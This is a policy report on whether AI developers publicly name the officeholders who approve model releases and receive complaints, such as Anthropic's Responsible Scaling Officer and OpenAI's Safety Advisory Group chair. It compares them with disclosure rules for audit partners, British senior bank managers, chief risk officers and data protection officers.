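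Neither company appears to have published its answers. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). The agency confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It generally has to keep subpoenaed material confidential while it investigates. Some of the names could become public in a complaint or at trial if the agency sues, possibly years after those people have changed jobs, but they may never be disclosed if it settles or drops the case.

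## Which developers name their officeholders as of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both name the people at the top of their safety arrangements: the chief executives, the directors and, at Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They disclose much less about the staff who regularly judge whether a model is safe enough. Jared Kaplan is the last person known to have been Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and the latest public confirmation that he held the role is a year old. OpenAI has named its head of safety, but the current chair of its Safety Advisory Group is not publicly known.

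The table gives the latest public information on each role. "Not found" means that public sources don't give a current name, though someone may well hold the post.

| Role | Power | Publicly known holder | Where the name appeared | Latest confirmation | Does the developer announce changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chief executive | Approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO | Dario Amodei | Prospectus | November 2026 | Securities rules now require it |
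| Anthropic: RSO | Approves Risk Reports jointly with the chief executive; approves development and release decisions | Jared Kaplan, last known | Anthropic's 2024 announcement; AIWI's commentary | December 2025 | It did in October 2024, but has not promised to do so again |
| Anthropic: board | Approves changes to the RSP and some Risk Reports | Named directors, chaired by Daniela Amodei | Prospectus; company announcements | November 2026 | Yes, and securities rules now require it |
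| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approves some Risk Reports; elects most directors | Named trustees | Company announcements; press | October 2026 | Recent appointments, yes |
| OpenAI: chief executive or designee | Makes final decisions | Sam Altman; designee not found | Company documents; press | November 2026 | No known announcement of a designee |
| OpenAI: SAG | Reviews models and recommends | Current chair and members not found | A spokesperson named Sandhini Agarwal as chair | April 2025 | No known announcement |
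| OpenAI: head of safety | Runs the safety teams | Saachi Jain | A spokesperson's statement to TNW | August 2026 | Only in reply to the press |
| OpenAI: Head of Preparedness | Leads technical work, with no formal say over releases | Current holder not found | Altman named Dylan Scandinaro on X | February 2026 | The last appointment, but not the exit |
| OpenAI: SSC | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Zico Kolter, chair | Memorandum with California; press | November 2026 | It announced the chair in 2024 |
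| Google DeepMind: two safety councils | Among the bodies that review plans for dangerous models | Shane Legg; Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Company blog post | April 2025 | Unclear |

### The powers of Anthropic's RSO

Version 3.4 of the RSP took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its page on the policy, on 2 December. In this version Anthropic commits to keeping the post of RSO and lists six duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and checks major contracts for consistency with the policy. The officer also makes sure the work gets enough resources, handles reports of breaches, and interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear.

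Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer hold the most important power, which is to jointly approve the Risk Reports the company publishes every three to six months. They receive each draft with colleagues' criticism and any comments from outside experts, then decide what the company may do next.

Anthropic provides no way to break a tie between its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The natural reading is that each has a veto, because a report that one refuses to sign lacks the approval the procedure requires. But the RSO is a member of staff, and the policy's governance section has no rule on who appoints or removes the officer. If the chief executive can, the RSO's veto lasts only as long as he tolerates it. Anthropic has not committed to telling outsiders if an RSO loses the job after refusing to sign, though they would very much want to know.

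The RSO can also affect whether the board and the trust vote on a Risk Report. They get a vote only when a comparison with other developers' risks plays "a major role" in the case for going ahead. Since the RSO makes the judgement calls on interpretation, the RSO would often decide what counts as major.

Anthropic must obtain an external review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the company's own research, if the public version leaves out information that matters to the overall level of risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each judge that it does, so the RSO could start an outside review that the chief executive did not want.

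Most releases don't coincide with a Risk Report. When a new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already publicly analysed, the company publishes a separate risk analysis, but it does not specify that the chief executive and the RSO must both sign that analysis. The check on these models is the RSO's general duty to approve release decisions, so the RSO may matter most between reports.

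Outsiders may be able to learn whether the RSO did the job. About once a year, Anthropic is to have a third party assess whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could presumably see who approved each report, though Anthropic does not promise to publish the findings. Anthropic also lists personal privacy as one reason for redacting public Risk Reports, so it could remove an approver's name, but under a rule added in July it would have to disclose that it had redacted something.

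All these powers come from the RSP, a voluntary document. Anthropic confirms in its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its safety practices, that its compliance framework for SB 53 is separate from the RSP. The chief executive and the RSO can propose changes to the RSO's powers, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

### Who the RSO is now

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over as RSO from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, and AIWI described him as still in the role in December 2025. He probably still is, since no successor has been reported. That is fairly weak evidence, though, because version 3.4 of the policy refers to the RSO only by title.

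In the year since the last confirmation, Anthropic also rewrote the RSP completely, in February 2026, and revised it four more times by July. A public log lists the changes to the text in each revision, but it doesn't track who holds the positions. In the October 2024 entry, for example, Anthropic recorded that it had expanded the RSO's duties but not that someone new had taken the job, which it had announced in a blog post the same day.

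Anthropic could settle the question by adding one line naming the officeholder to the page where it keeps each version of the policy, which it already updates regularly. The line would need a date so that readers could tell whether the name was still current.

### The blanks in the complaints policy

Anthropic's RSP page also links to its policy on reporting breaches and protecting the people who report them. AIWI reported in December 2025 that reports under this policy go to the RSO through NAVEX, a reporting service that allows anonymity. Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and directors, but according to AIWI, research partners and organisations that test its models could apparently use the channel too.

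In the version it published in 2026, Anthropic left blank the names of the senior leaders who can receive a report instead of the RSO. Employees presumably have a copy with the names filled in, because the alternative would be of little use to them without the names. An outside tester may have only the public copy. If the tester suspects that Anthropic has broken its policy but does not want to tell the RSO, who is responsible for carrying it out, the tester would have to ask someone at Anthropic who else can receive the report.

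The blanks also prevent outsiders from checking Anthropic's promise that at least one recipient will be an executive who does not report to the RSO. In 2024, a LessWrong reader was able to object to Daniela Amodei as an alternative recipient only because an employee had named her. Outsiders could not make that kind of objection from the 2026 document.

The objection has, if anything, become stronger. The president receives complaints about the RSO's conduct and, according to the prospectus, also chairs the board. The RSO approves Risk Reports together with the president's brother, so a serious complaint about one of those approvals could easily be about both men.

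A company has decent reasons not to publish these names. The people named could receive abuse or many unrelated complaints, and the list would go out of date whenever one of them changed jobs. These reasons are weaker for top executives, whose names and positions are already public.

### Anthropic's directors, trustees and prospectus

Anthropic is much more open about its directors and trustees. When the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, Anthropic's announcement included his background and a statement from Daniela Amodei. His appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority. Anthropic also announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the trust. The most recent known addition to the trust is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, reported on 21 October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist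 Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

The public can read biographies of the people who may occasionally have to vote on a Risk Report, but only an old blog post about one of the two people who always have to. Anthropic may not intend anything by this difference, since companies customarily announce directors and the trust is a large part of Anthropic's public case that it can resist commercial pressure.

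The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, first filed publicly on 26 October 2026, adds a good deal about who controls the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, describes a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise roughly $58 billion to $64 billion, including proceeds to existing shareholders. The shares began trading on 19 November.

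The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven cofounders are the initial members of a separate company that holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Kaplan is a cofounder, so he is presumably a member. If he is still RSO, the person who checks the company's releases also has a share in the largest block of votes. That could make him harder to sideline than an ordinary compliance officer, but it makes him less independent of the business.

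*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion piece for Fortune, summarises the prospectus's account of how the company decides on releases. A group called the Frontier Red Team analyses how each new model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case and may delay the model, limit who can use it or withhold it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this process. The committee was disclosed only recently, and in the RSP Anthropic gives the approval powers to the full board.

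It is harder to find out from the prospectus who makes the final decision. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that it was not immediately clear who would decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, director of a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Sharma learned more by reading the prospectus alongside the RSP, which assigns the decision to the chief executive and the RSO. An investor therefore needs a voluntary policy to learn who makes one of the company's most valuable decisions, and must then find out who the RSO is. The obvious place to look is Kaplan's biography in the prospectus, if Anthropic counts him as an executive officer and the RSO role as one of his positions.

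Sharma still saw gaps in the combined picture. He wanted to know how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement among its managers, board and trust, and who makes sure that the required approvals come before a release. He recommended that any AI company that overrides a pause should identify the decision-maker and record the reasons before it releases the model. These records would be internal, so the public would not necessarily see them, but they would give a court or regulator the evidence it would need later.

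Ordinary shareholders can do little to enforce the trust's side of the arrangement. According to Sharma, outside investors can enforce the trust agreement only if they together hold at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year and keep that share until the case ends. Otherwise they depend on the trustees, the company or the founders' company to act, although they may have legal remedies for other wrongs.

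Frazier described the choice of the five trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The public can at least look up who the trustees are. Frazier's reasoning also applies to the RSO, whose power depends just as much on one person's willingness to disagree with the chief executive.

### OpenAI's known and unknown officeholders

OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise its Preparedness Framework, but in mid-November Stokel-Walker still described the final decision as resting with Sam Altman or someone he designates. A search finds no named designee. Altman may never have appointed one, or he may appoint a different person for each case.

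The largest gap in disclosure is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). A search found no named successor to Sandhini Agarwal as chair and no list of members. Since the chair makes any final decisions for the group, OpenAI could fill most of the gap by naming the current chair.

More is known about who manages the safety teams. In August OpenAI confirmed Saachi Jain as head of safety, but it did not name the three research leaders who report to her. This information is four months old, a long time given how often OpenAI's safety positions change hands. A search found no one named as Head of Preparedness after Dylan Scandinaro.

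The public therefore knows who manages the safety work and who makes the final decision, but not who advises in between.

OpenAI is most open about its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In September 2024, it announced Zico Kolter as chair and listed three other members: Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. All four were OpenAI directors at the time, so any change to the board in the more than two years since could also have changed the committee.

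In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit to which the SSC belongs. Stokel-Walker presents his appointment and Kolter's position as steps to reduce the influence of commercial interests. Like Kolter, Christiano can attend the commercial company's board meetings but cannot vote. A seat on the foundation's board is separate from a seat on the SSC, and the accounts of Christiano's appointment do not prove that he has both.

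Because these names are public, outsiders can examine how independent the directors are by comparing the foundation's board with the commercial company's. The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors, which gives it a lot of power on paper, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Nobody outside OpenAI can check the SAG's members in this way, although a member with a large shareholding or a product to launch would have a similar conflict of interest.

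Aprill also said that it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because the law requires them to publish so little. These limited requirements probably explain much of the pattern at both companies. Investors, charity regulators and securities rules all push companies to identify directors and top executives, but it is mostly up to the company whether to name an RSO or an SAG chair publicly.

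### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, spreads decisions over several bodies. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reached a warning threshold, governance bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve the response plan. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company carried out the framework.

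An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework listed councils only as examples, so a reader could not tell which council would decide in a particular case or what would happen if two of them disagreed. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found the division of powers unclear in the summer of 2026.

In an April 2025 blog post about its approach to safety, the company named Shane Legg, a cofounder, as the leader of the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, then chief operating officer, and Helen King as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council. This is better than OpenAI's disclosure about the SAG because the company named the chairs unprompted. But the post did not list the other members, and it is now twenty months old.

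The other large developers' frameworks of 2025 relied on titles and groups:

- **Microsoft** gave the final decision on releasing a high-risk model to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates. It did not name them in the framework.
- **Meta** left the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. It did not identify the team's members in the text.
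- **Amazon** was more specific. Staff who found that a model had passed a critical threshold were to report it to the senior vice president of the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. These are titles too, but the first two are senior enough that an outsider can usually look up who holds them.
- **xAI** wrote in August 2025 that it intended to designate an owner for each main type of risk. It did not name any in the framework.

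Any of the four may have changed its arrangements or named someone elsewhere since then. Amazon's approach has one practical advantage over a specially created safety title: the press usually notices when a chief security officer leaves a large listed company, whereas a change of RSO or SAG chair can go unnoticed outside the developer.

SaferAI's ratings of other developers with frameworks, such as G42, Cohere and Nvidia, cover how each company assigns responsibility for risk but not whether it names the people responsible.

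## What happened where other industries had to name responsible individuals

AI developers can mostly choose whether to name the people who judge their models. Accounting firms in Britain and the United States have to name the partner who leads each audit of a listed company, and British banks have to register their senior managers. Auditing provides the most useful evidence, because the American rule did little except make the partner's name public. American investors seem to use the names once a few years of them are available, but it is much less clear whether naming makes auditors more careful. Banking regulators report bigger changes in behaviour, but they also imposed personal duties and fines on the named managers, and they have measured the results less well.

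### A signature in Britain, a form in America

An accounting firm audits a company's accounts and issues an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. One of the firm's partners, called the engagement partner, runs the audit. In most cases, investors in both countries used to see only the firm's name.

A 2006 EU directive required member states to make audit partners personally sign the audit report. In exceptional cases, member states may keep the signature from the public if publishing it would put someone in serious and immediate danger, but the regulator must still know the partner's name. Britain, then a member, introduced mandatory disclosure on 6 April 2008, according to *Partner industry specialization and audit pricing in the United Kingdom* (2019). Partners began signing reports for financial years that ended in April 2009 or later.

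The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), also first considered having partners sign audit reports. In 2009 it suggested that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable. The accounting firms replied that partners were already accountable enough and that publishing their names would attract lawsuits. After six years of argument, the board settled for having firms name the partner in a separate document, Form AP, which they have had to file for audit reports issued since 31 January 2017.

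The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) explains why the board chose to have audit partners named on a separate form. A company selling shares often has to include its audit report in the offering documents. If the report named the partner, the partner might have to consent to its inclusion and could become personally liable for errors. Naming the partner on the form avoids both problems. Investor groups had wanted the partner's signature but accepted the form as second best.

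Firms file Form AP within 35 days of the audit report's first appearance in an SEC filing, or within ten days for a share offering. Anyone can search the forms online. Each partner has an identification number. A partner who moves to another firm gets a new number, but the new firm must also list the old ones, so outsiders can follow a partner's career across firms.

Some commenters on the draft wanted firms to give notice whenever a partner changed, but the board didn't adopt this. Form AP covers completed audits, so a new partner's name appears only after the next report, and investors may learn of a handover many months after it happens.

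### What happened to the audits

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits from the years just before and after the signature rule, using companies in the United States and other European countries as a comparison group. Audit quality can't be observed directly, so they looked for signs of it in the accounts. One sign is abnormal accruals, accounting entries that rest on management's judgement and seem larger than the business justifies.

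These entries shrank after partners began to sign. Fewer companies barely reached an earnings threshold, which can be a sign of manipulated figures, and auditors qualified their opinions more often. Average audit fees rose by about 0.2%, an increase that was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between clients.

That result supports naming, but the SEC notice points out two problems with it. Britain introduced several other audit and reporting rules at about the same time, and the study covers the financial crisis, when auditors had plenty of other reasons to be careful. The notice also describes research in the Netherlands that found no statistically significant change in audit quality after partners there had to start signing too. The researchers suggested that Dutch audits may already have been good enough to leave little room for improvement.

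The first American studies had conflicting results. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose in the first year of Form AP, and that auditors finished sooner. They also collected details about the newly named partners, such as their education, workload and social connections. Several of these were associated with differences in fees or delay, but none with differences in quality.

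Cunningham, Li (who also co-wrote the British study) and colleagues made the same kind of before-and-after comparison in *What's in a Name?* (2019) and got a similar result. Their samples ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. In the first year of naming, abnormal accruals and the estimated risk of misstated accounts fell, and audit fees rose. Auditors also seemed to make more mistakes in their opinions on companies' internal controls, so even this simple comparison wasn't entirely favourable.

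They then asked whether naming had caused any of this, using a difference-in-differences design. The researcher measures the change at companies that the new rule affects and subtracts the change over the same period at companies that it doesn't:

effect = (affected companies after − before) − (comparison companies after − before)

Suppose doubtful entries fall from 10% to 8% of assets where partners are newly named, and from 10% to 8.5% where naming practice has not changed. The estimated effect of naming would be two percentage points in a before-and-after study but only half a point in this design, because the other 1.5 points would probably have happened anyway.

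The subtraction works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers can check that they did so beforehand, as Cunningham and colleagues did for most of their measures, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards. So the choice of comparison group matters a great deal, and the study used three:

- **Companies that had already named the partner.** The researchers searched the websites of 1,500 large and medium-sized listed companies for recordings and transcripts of annual meetings. For the 2016 meetings they found 167 companies whose material identified the partner.
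- **Companies whose audit reports came out just before the rule took effect**, between July 2016 and 30 January 2017.
- **British companies**, whose partners had been signing for years.

Most of the apparent improvement disappeared, with eight of nine quality measures showing no significant effect against the two American comparison groups. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner relative to good news, but accounting researchers dispute how well the standard test measures this. Fees rose about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other two groups.

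The researchers found no significant effect, and they had enough data to rule out a large one, at least for the first year. In one of the main comparisons, the plausible range for the change in abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. Carcello and Li's estimate for Britain was a fall of 4.1%, well outside that range.

The study could still have missed some of the benefit. If a mention at an annual meeting puts less pressure on a partner than an entry in a national database, Form AP also affected the first comparison group, and subtracting that group's change would hide part of the benefit. Partners in the second group knew their names would be public the following year, so they may have become more careful early. One year is also a short time for a reputation to matter. The study did find lower abnormal accruals at some companies with weak controls or a high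 risk of being sued, where one would expect a nervous partner to try harder, but this didn't hold across the other measures.

### Why the British and American findings differ

Differences in method probably explain some of the gap. Burke and colleagues relied on changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues reproduced much of that pattern, then showed that similar companies had changed too. Carcello and Li did use comparison companies, but these were foreign, and the financial crisis may have affected them differently.

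The rules also differed. British partners sign the document that investors read, while American partners are named on a form that someone else in the firm can file weeks later and that the PCAOB designed to avoid adding liability. American partners already faced PCAOB inspections and more lawsuits than British partners, so they may have had less room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations with their data, and nobody has run an experiment in which some American partners sign and others are only named on the form.

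### Later evidence from auditing

Investors hardly reacted when firms first filed the forms, which makes sense because a name means nothing to someone who has never heard of the person. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) looks at cases where a company had to correct its published accounts, and follows the share prices of other companies that had the same audit partner but had not corrected anything.

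Those shares did worse than those of other companies affected by the news, by 0.86 percentage points on average. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $8.6 million because its auditor had made a mistake elsewhere. The drop was larger when the correction was more serious and when the client was small, risky or unprofitable. The analysis was meant to exclude effects that earlier work had found, such as investors marking down every client of the same accounting firm.

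This is the best evidence that outsiders use names when they can connect them to a track record. It only covers investors, though, and doesn't show that partners do better work as a result. (Aobdia advises the PCAOB, which introduced the rule, although the views in the study are the authors' own.) *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that financial analysts in Britain had better information after partners began to sign, and that better audits explained part of the improvement.

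A partner's track record can also mislead. The SEC notice cites the accounting scholar William Kinney's objection to research on Swedish partners. If firms give their best partners the riskiest clients, those partners may end up with the worst-looking records.

Naming may also make people defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) reports that after the American rule, auditors issued more going-concern warnings, which express doubt that a company will survive, and more of those warnings turned out to be false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues had avoided this measure because a new accounting standard on the same subject took effect at about the same time, so the rule may not be the only cause. Still, one would expect this pattern if partners were protecting themselves, because a partner looks negligent when a client collapses without a warning, while a needless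 warning mostly hurts the client.

In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye present a theoretical model in which publicly naming audit partners helps rival employers spot the good ones. A firm that wants to keep its talent may then give a strong partner assignments that hold back the partner's career, even if the audits get worse. They did not observe this in practice.

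Australia has required audit partners to be named since the 1970s, and the names have also been useful to researchers. CPA Practice Advisor reported a study by Gary Monroe and three colleagues on partners who depended heavily on fees from a network of linked clients. Such partners had about a 3.3% chance of issuing a going-concern warning, compared with 7.3% without that dependence. Researchers could not have looked for this conflict of interest if they had known only which firm did each audit.

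The accounting firm KPMG withheld the names of partners involved in a scandal over confidential information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) explains that investors therefore couldn't tell which clients had lost a partner to the scandal and which had changed partners on the normal schedule. Similarly, when a safety officer at an AI developer moves to "other work", outsiders can't tell whether the change was routine.

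### British banks and the Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In its 2013 report, the commission argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks in March 2016. Regulators extended it to insurers in 2018 and to most other financial firms in 2019.

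Two regulators run it: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England and watches over the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat customers and markets. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the parts fit together:

- **Approval.** A regulator must approve anyone taking a senior management role, such as chief executive, head of operations or chair of the risk committee.
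- **A statement of responsibilities.** Each senior manager has a document setting out what they answer for. The firm also draws a map of everyone's responsibilities, and it must give certain duties, such as making whistleblowing work, to somebody by name.
- **A personal duty.** Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the business they are responsible for. Regulators can fine them if they don't.
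- **Certification and references.** Firms check every year that other risk-taking staff are fit for their jobs, and must obtain references covering the past six years.

The public can look up approved senior managers on the FCA's online register, which also has a directory of certified staff. Firms must update most directory entries within 20 working days and report departures within seven, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). The statements of responsibilities, which set out exactly what each senior manager has agreed to do, go to the regulators and are not on the register.

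The PRA's review was very positive. It surveyed 140 firms, and about 95% of those who answered thought the regime had improved behaviour. Around 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. These figures are weak evidence, since few banks would want to tell their regulator that its flagship policy had failed, and the PRA itself urged some caution. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 firms involved.

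A separate survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, was more encouraging. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That is a real improvement, but there was no comparison group, and banks were trying to repair their reputations in many other ways at the time.

The more objective figures in the PRA's review are less favourable to the regime. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, across roughly 7,850 senior roles, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, which it called a modest number. It also couldn't confirm that the regime had made firms cut bonuses more often after something went wrong. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior role, although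 firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, probably some of them because a refusal looked likely.

Enforcement has been slow. Between January 2016 and late 2020 the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the completed cases were mainly about conduct under the older rules. According to the law firm Linklaters, the first penalty for breaking the new senior manager conduct rules came in April 2023, seven years after the regime began. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that disrupted service to the bank's customers. TSB itself had paid £48.5 million.

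Other cases have followed, many of them about what managers told the regulator. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a substantial penalty against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* covers the FCA's decision that a manager at BancTrust should have disclosed action by foreign authorities. The law firm sees a trend towards punishing managers for this kind of non-disclosure. But there have been only a handful of penalties in ten years, so if the regime works, it must work mainly through supervisors' questions and managers' fear of being penalised.

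The UK government is now loosening the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to report changes to statements of responsibilities, according to Chambers (2026). When a senior manager leaves suddenly, firms used to have 12 weeks to get a replacement approved. They now have 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides. Further changes would cut the number of roles that need approval in advance and take the statements of responsibilities out of the statute, as Mondaq reported. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) says the aim is to reduce the burden without undermining the regime's overall effect. The bill was still in the House of Lords in July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

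### The name and the liability behind it

Britain's previous system already named senior people, so naming alone doesn't explain the new regime's results. Regulators had approved close to 14,800 people for senior roles at banks and insurers, and the public register listed them. Anyone could have looked up who ran a failing bank's trading business in 2008. Regulators lacked both a document proving that a particular failure was that person's job to prevent and a duty they could enforce.

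The banking reform changed duties and penalties but left the public's access to names largely unchanged. Managers and supervisors reported a great deal of change after it. Form AP published names but was designed to avoid adding liability, and researchers found little change in how auditors worked in its first year.

Judging by these results, clear duties with consequences probably do more than publicity. But the comparison is rough, because the audit researchers tested for effects with comparison groups, while the PRA mostly asked people's opinions. A survey of audit partners in 2018 might also have produced very positive answers. Britain's signature rule falls between publicity and duties with consequences, because signing may affect both a partner's conscience and their legal position, and Carcello and Li's design doesn't separate the two effects.

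### Disclosing the removal of a chief risk officer

Banks also have a chief risk officer, whose job is quite close to that of Anthropic's RSO. This officer monitors the risks that the bank's profit-making departments create, and sometimes has to tell colleagues to stop. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulators, covered this role in its 2015 *Corporate governance principles for banks*.

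Under these principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. If the bank removes the officer, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The officer should have no responsibility for any business that brings in revenue and, in principle, should not hold another senior executive job.

The rule on removal guards against a chief executive replacing an inconvenient risk officer with someone more pliable. Public disclosure makes such a replacement embarrassing, and the conversation with the supervisor makes it harder to invent a reason. The bank doesn't have to tell the public why the officer left, so it can keep personal matters between itself and the supervisor.

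The principles are guidance for national regulators and don't bind banks directly. No study seems to isolate the effect of disclosing removals the way the audit research isolated the effect of disclosing names, so the case for the rule rests on its logic. One weakness of the rule is that banks can usually arrange for an unwanted officer to resign, and a resignation may not count as a removal.

### Data protection officers

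The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, requires public bodies and many companies that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation on the law, monitors its compliance, and deals with the regulator. Article 37 requires the organisation to publish the officer's contact details and give them to the regulator, but does not require it to publish the officer's name.

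The contact details are published so that people who think a company is misusing their data, or employees who have noticed a problem, can reach the officer without going through the department they want to complain about. A working email address or telephone number is enough for that, so European regulators' guidance from 2017 says the published details need not include a name, though publishing it may be good practice. The guidance treats telling the regulator the name as essential and recommends telling staff as well. The law itself requires a name when an organisation reports a data breach to the regulator.

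The organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. They can hold another position only if it creates no conflict of interest, which under the guidance normally rules out the chief executive and the heads of departments such as marketing and IT. The officer isn't personally liable for the organisation's breaches. A company that fails to appoint an officer or publish the details can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

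An unnamed data protection officer with a monitored inbox and protection against dismissal may well help a complainant more than a named one without either. But this arrangement suits data protection officers because they advise the company and don't decide what it does with personal data, which gives the public less reason to want to know who they are.

### What would carry over to an AI developer

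Form AP ties a name to one finished piece of work, and this is the easiest feature to copy. A developer could state in each model's safety report who approved the release. The entry would stay accurate after that person changed jobs because it records a past decision, and a court or journalist could still use it years later. OpenAI's report on Astra attributes the final decision to "OpenAI leadership" and could give a name there instead.

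The reaction of investors would be much harder to reproduce. It depends on thousands of audits a year, partners who each have several clients, and corrected company accounts, which are a public and fairly standard sign of failure. An RSO works for one company and approves a few major models a year, so outsiders would have very few cases to judge them on. Most of those approvals will never have a clear outcome, and a run of safe releases might reflect good judgement or just luck. Kinney's objection would also be stronger, since the officer at the company with the most dangerous models would face the hardest decisions.

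A developer can't recreate the British banking regime by publishing names, because the regime's approvals and fines require a regulator with legal powers. But it could voluntarily write a statement of responsibilities for each safety decision role and limit how long a stand-in can serve. Anthropic's list of the RSO's six duties covers much of what such a statement would need. OpenAI has published less about what its Head of Preparedness or head of safety must personally answer for.

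The Basel rule on removals fits AI developers well and needs no new law. Developers have tended to announce appointments but not departures, and the rule would cover the departures. It would need firmer wording, because a company could call almost any removal a promotion. OpenAI described Madry's move in 2024 as a bigger role in research. A promise to disclose every change of officeholder, whatever the reason, would avoid that argument. The second half of the rule, discussing the reasons with a supervisor, is harder to apply because most AI developers have no equivalent of a banking supervisor. The Basel restriction on holding two senior jobs would also, at least in principle, have ruled out both people publicly known to have served as Anthropic's RSO.

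The data protection approach would suit complaints better than release decisions, because a contact address doesn't show who approved a model. Anthropic could leave the names blank in its published complaints policy and still give outside testers a separate address for each recipient, so that a tester worried about the RSO could avoid the RSO's inbox. Developers could give the names to a regulator, much as New York will require for its points of contact.

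## Whether naming officeholders makes AI developers more accountable

Publishing an officeholder's name gives outsiders someone to question, and lets them look for conflicts of interest and notice when someone else takes over the post. It may also make the officeholder more careful. But naming someone can expose them to threats or undeserved blame, and can make a group's decision look like one person's. Jared Kaplan is the best test case so far. Anthropic named him as its Responsible Scaling Officer, and he later publicly defended dropping the best-known commitment in the policy he was responsible for carrying out.

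Hardly anyone in the AI debate seems to have argued specifically about naming officeholders, so several of these arguments come from other fields. One exception is a proposal, from an online discussion of Anthropic's governance, that a member of the company's alignment team should report directly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ideally the trust would employ this person, who would own no Anthropic shares and would be publicly identified.

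### Kaplan's interview

Until February 2026, Anthropic described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, though Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. Version 3.0 dropped the promise. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that TIME published an interview with Kaplan on 24 February, the day of the change.

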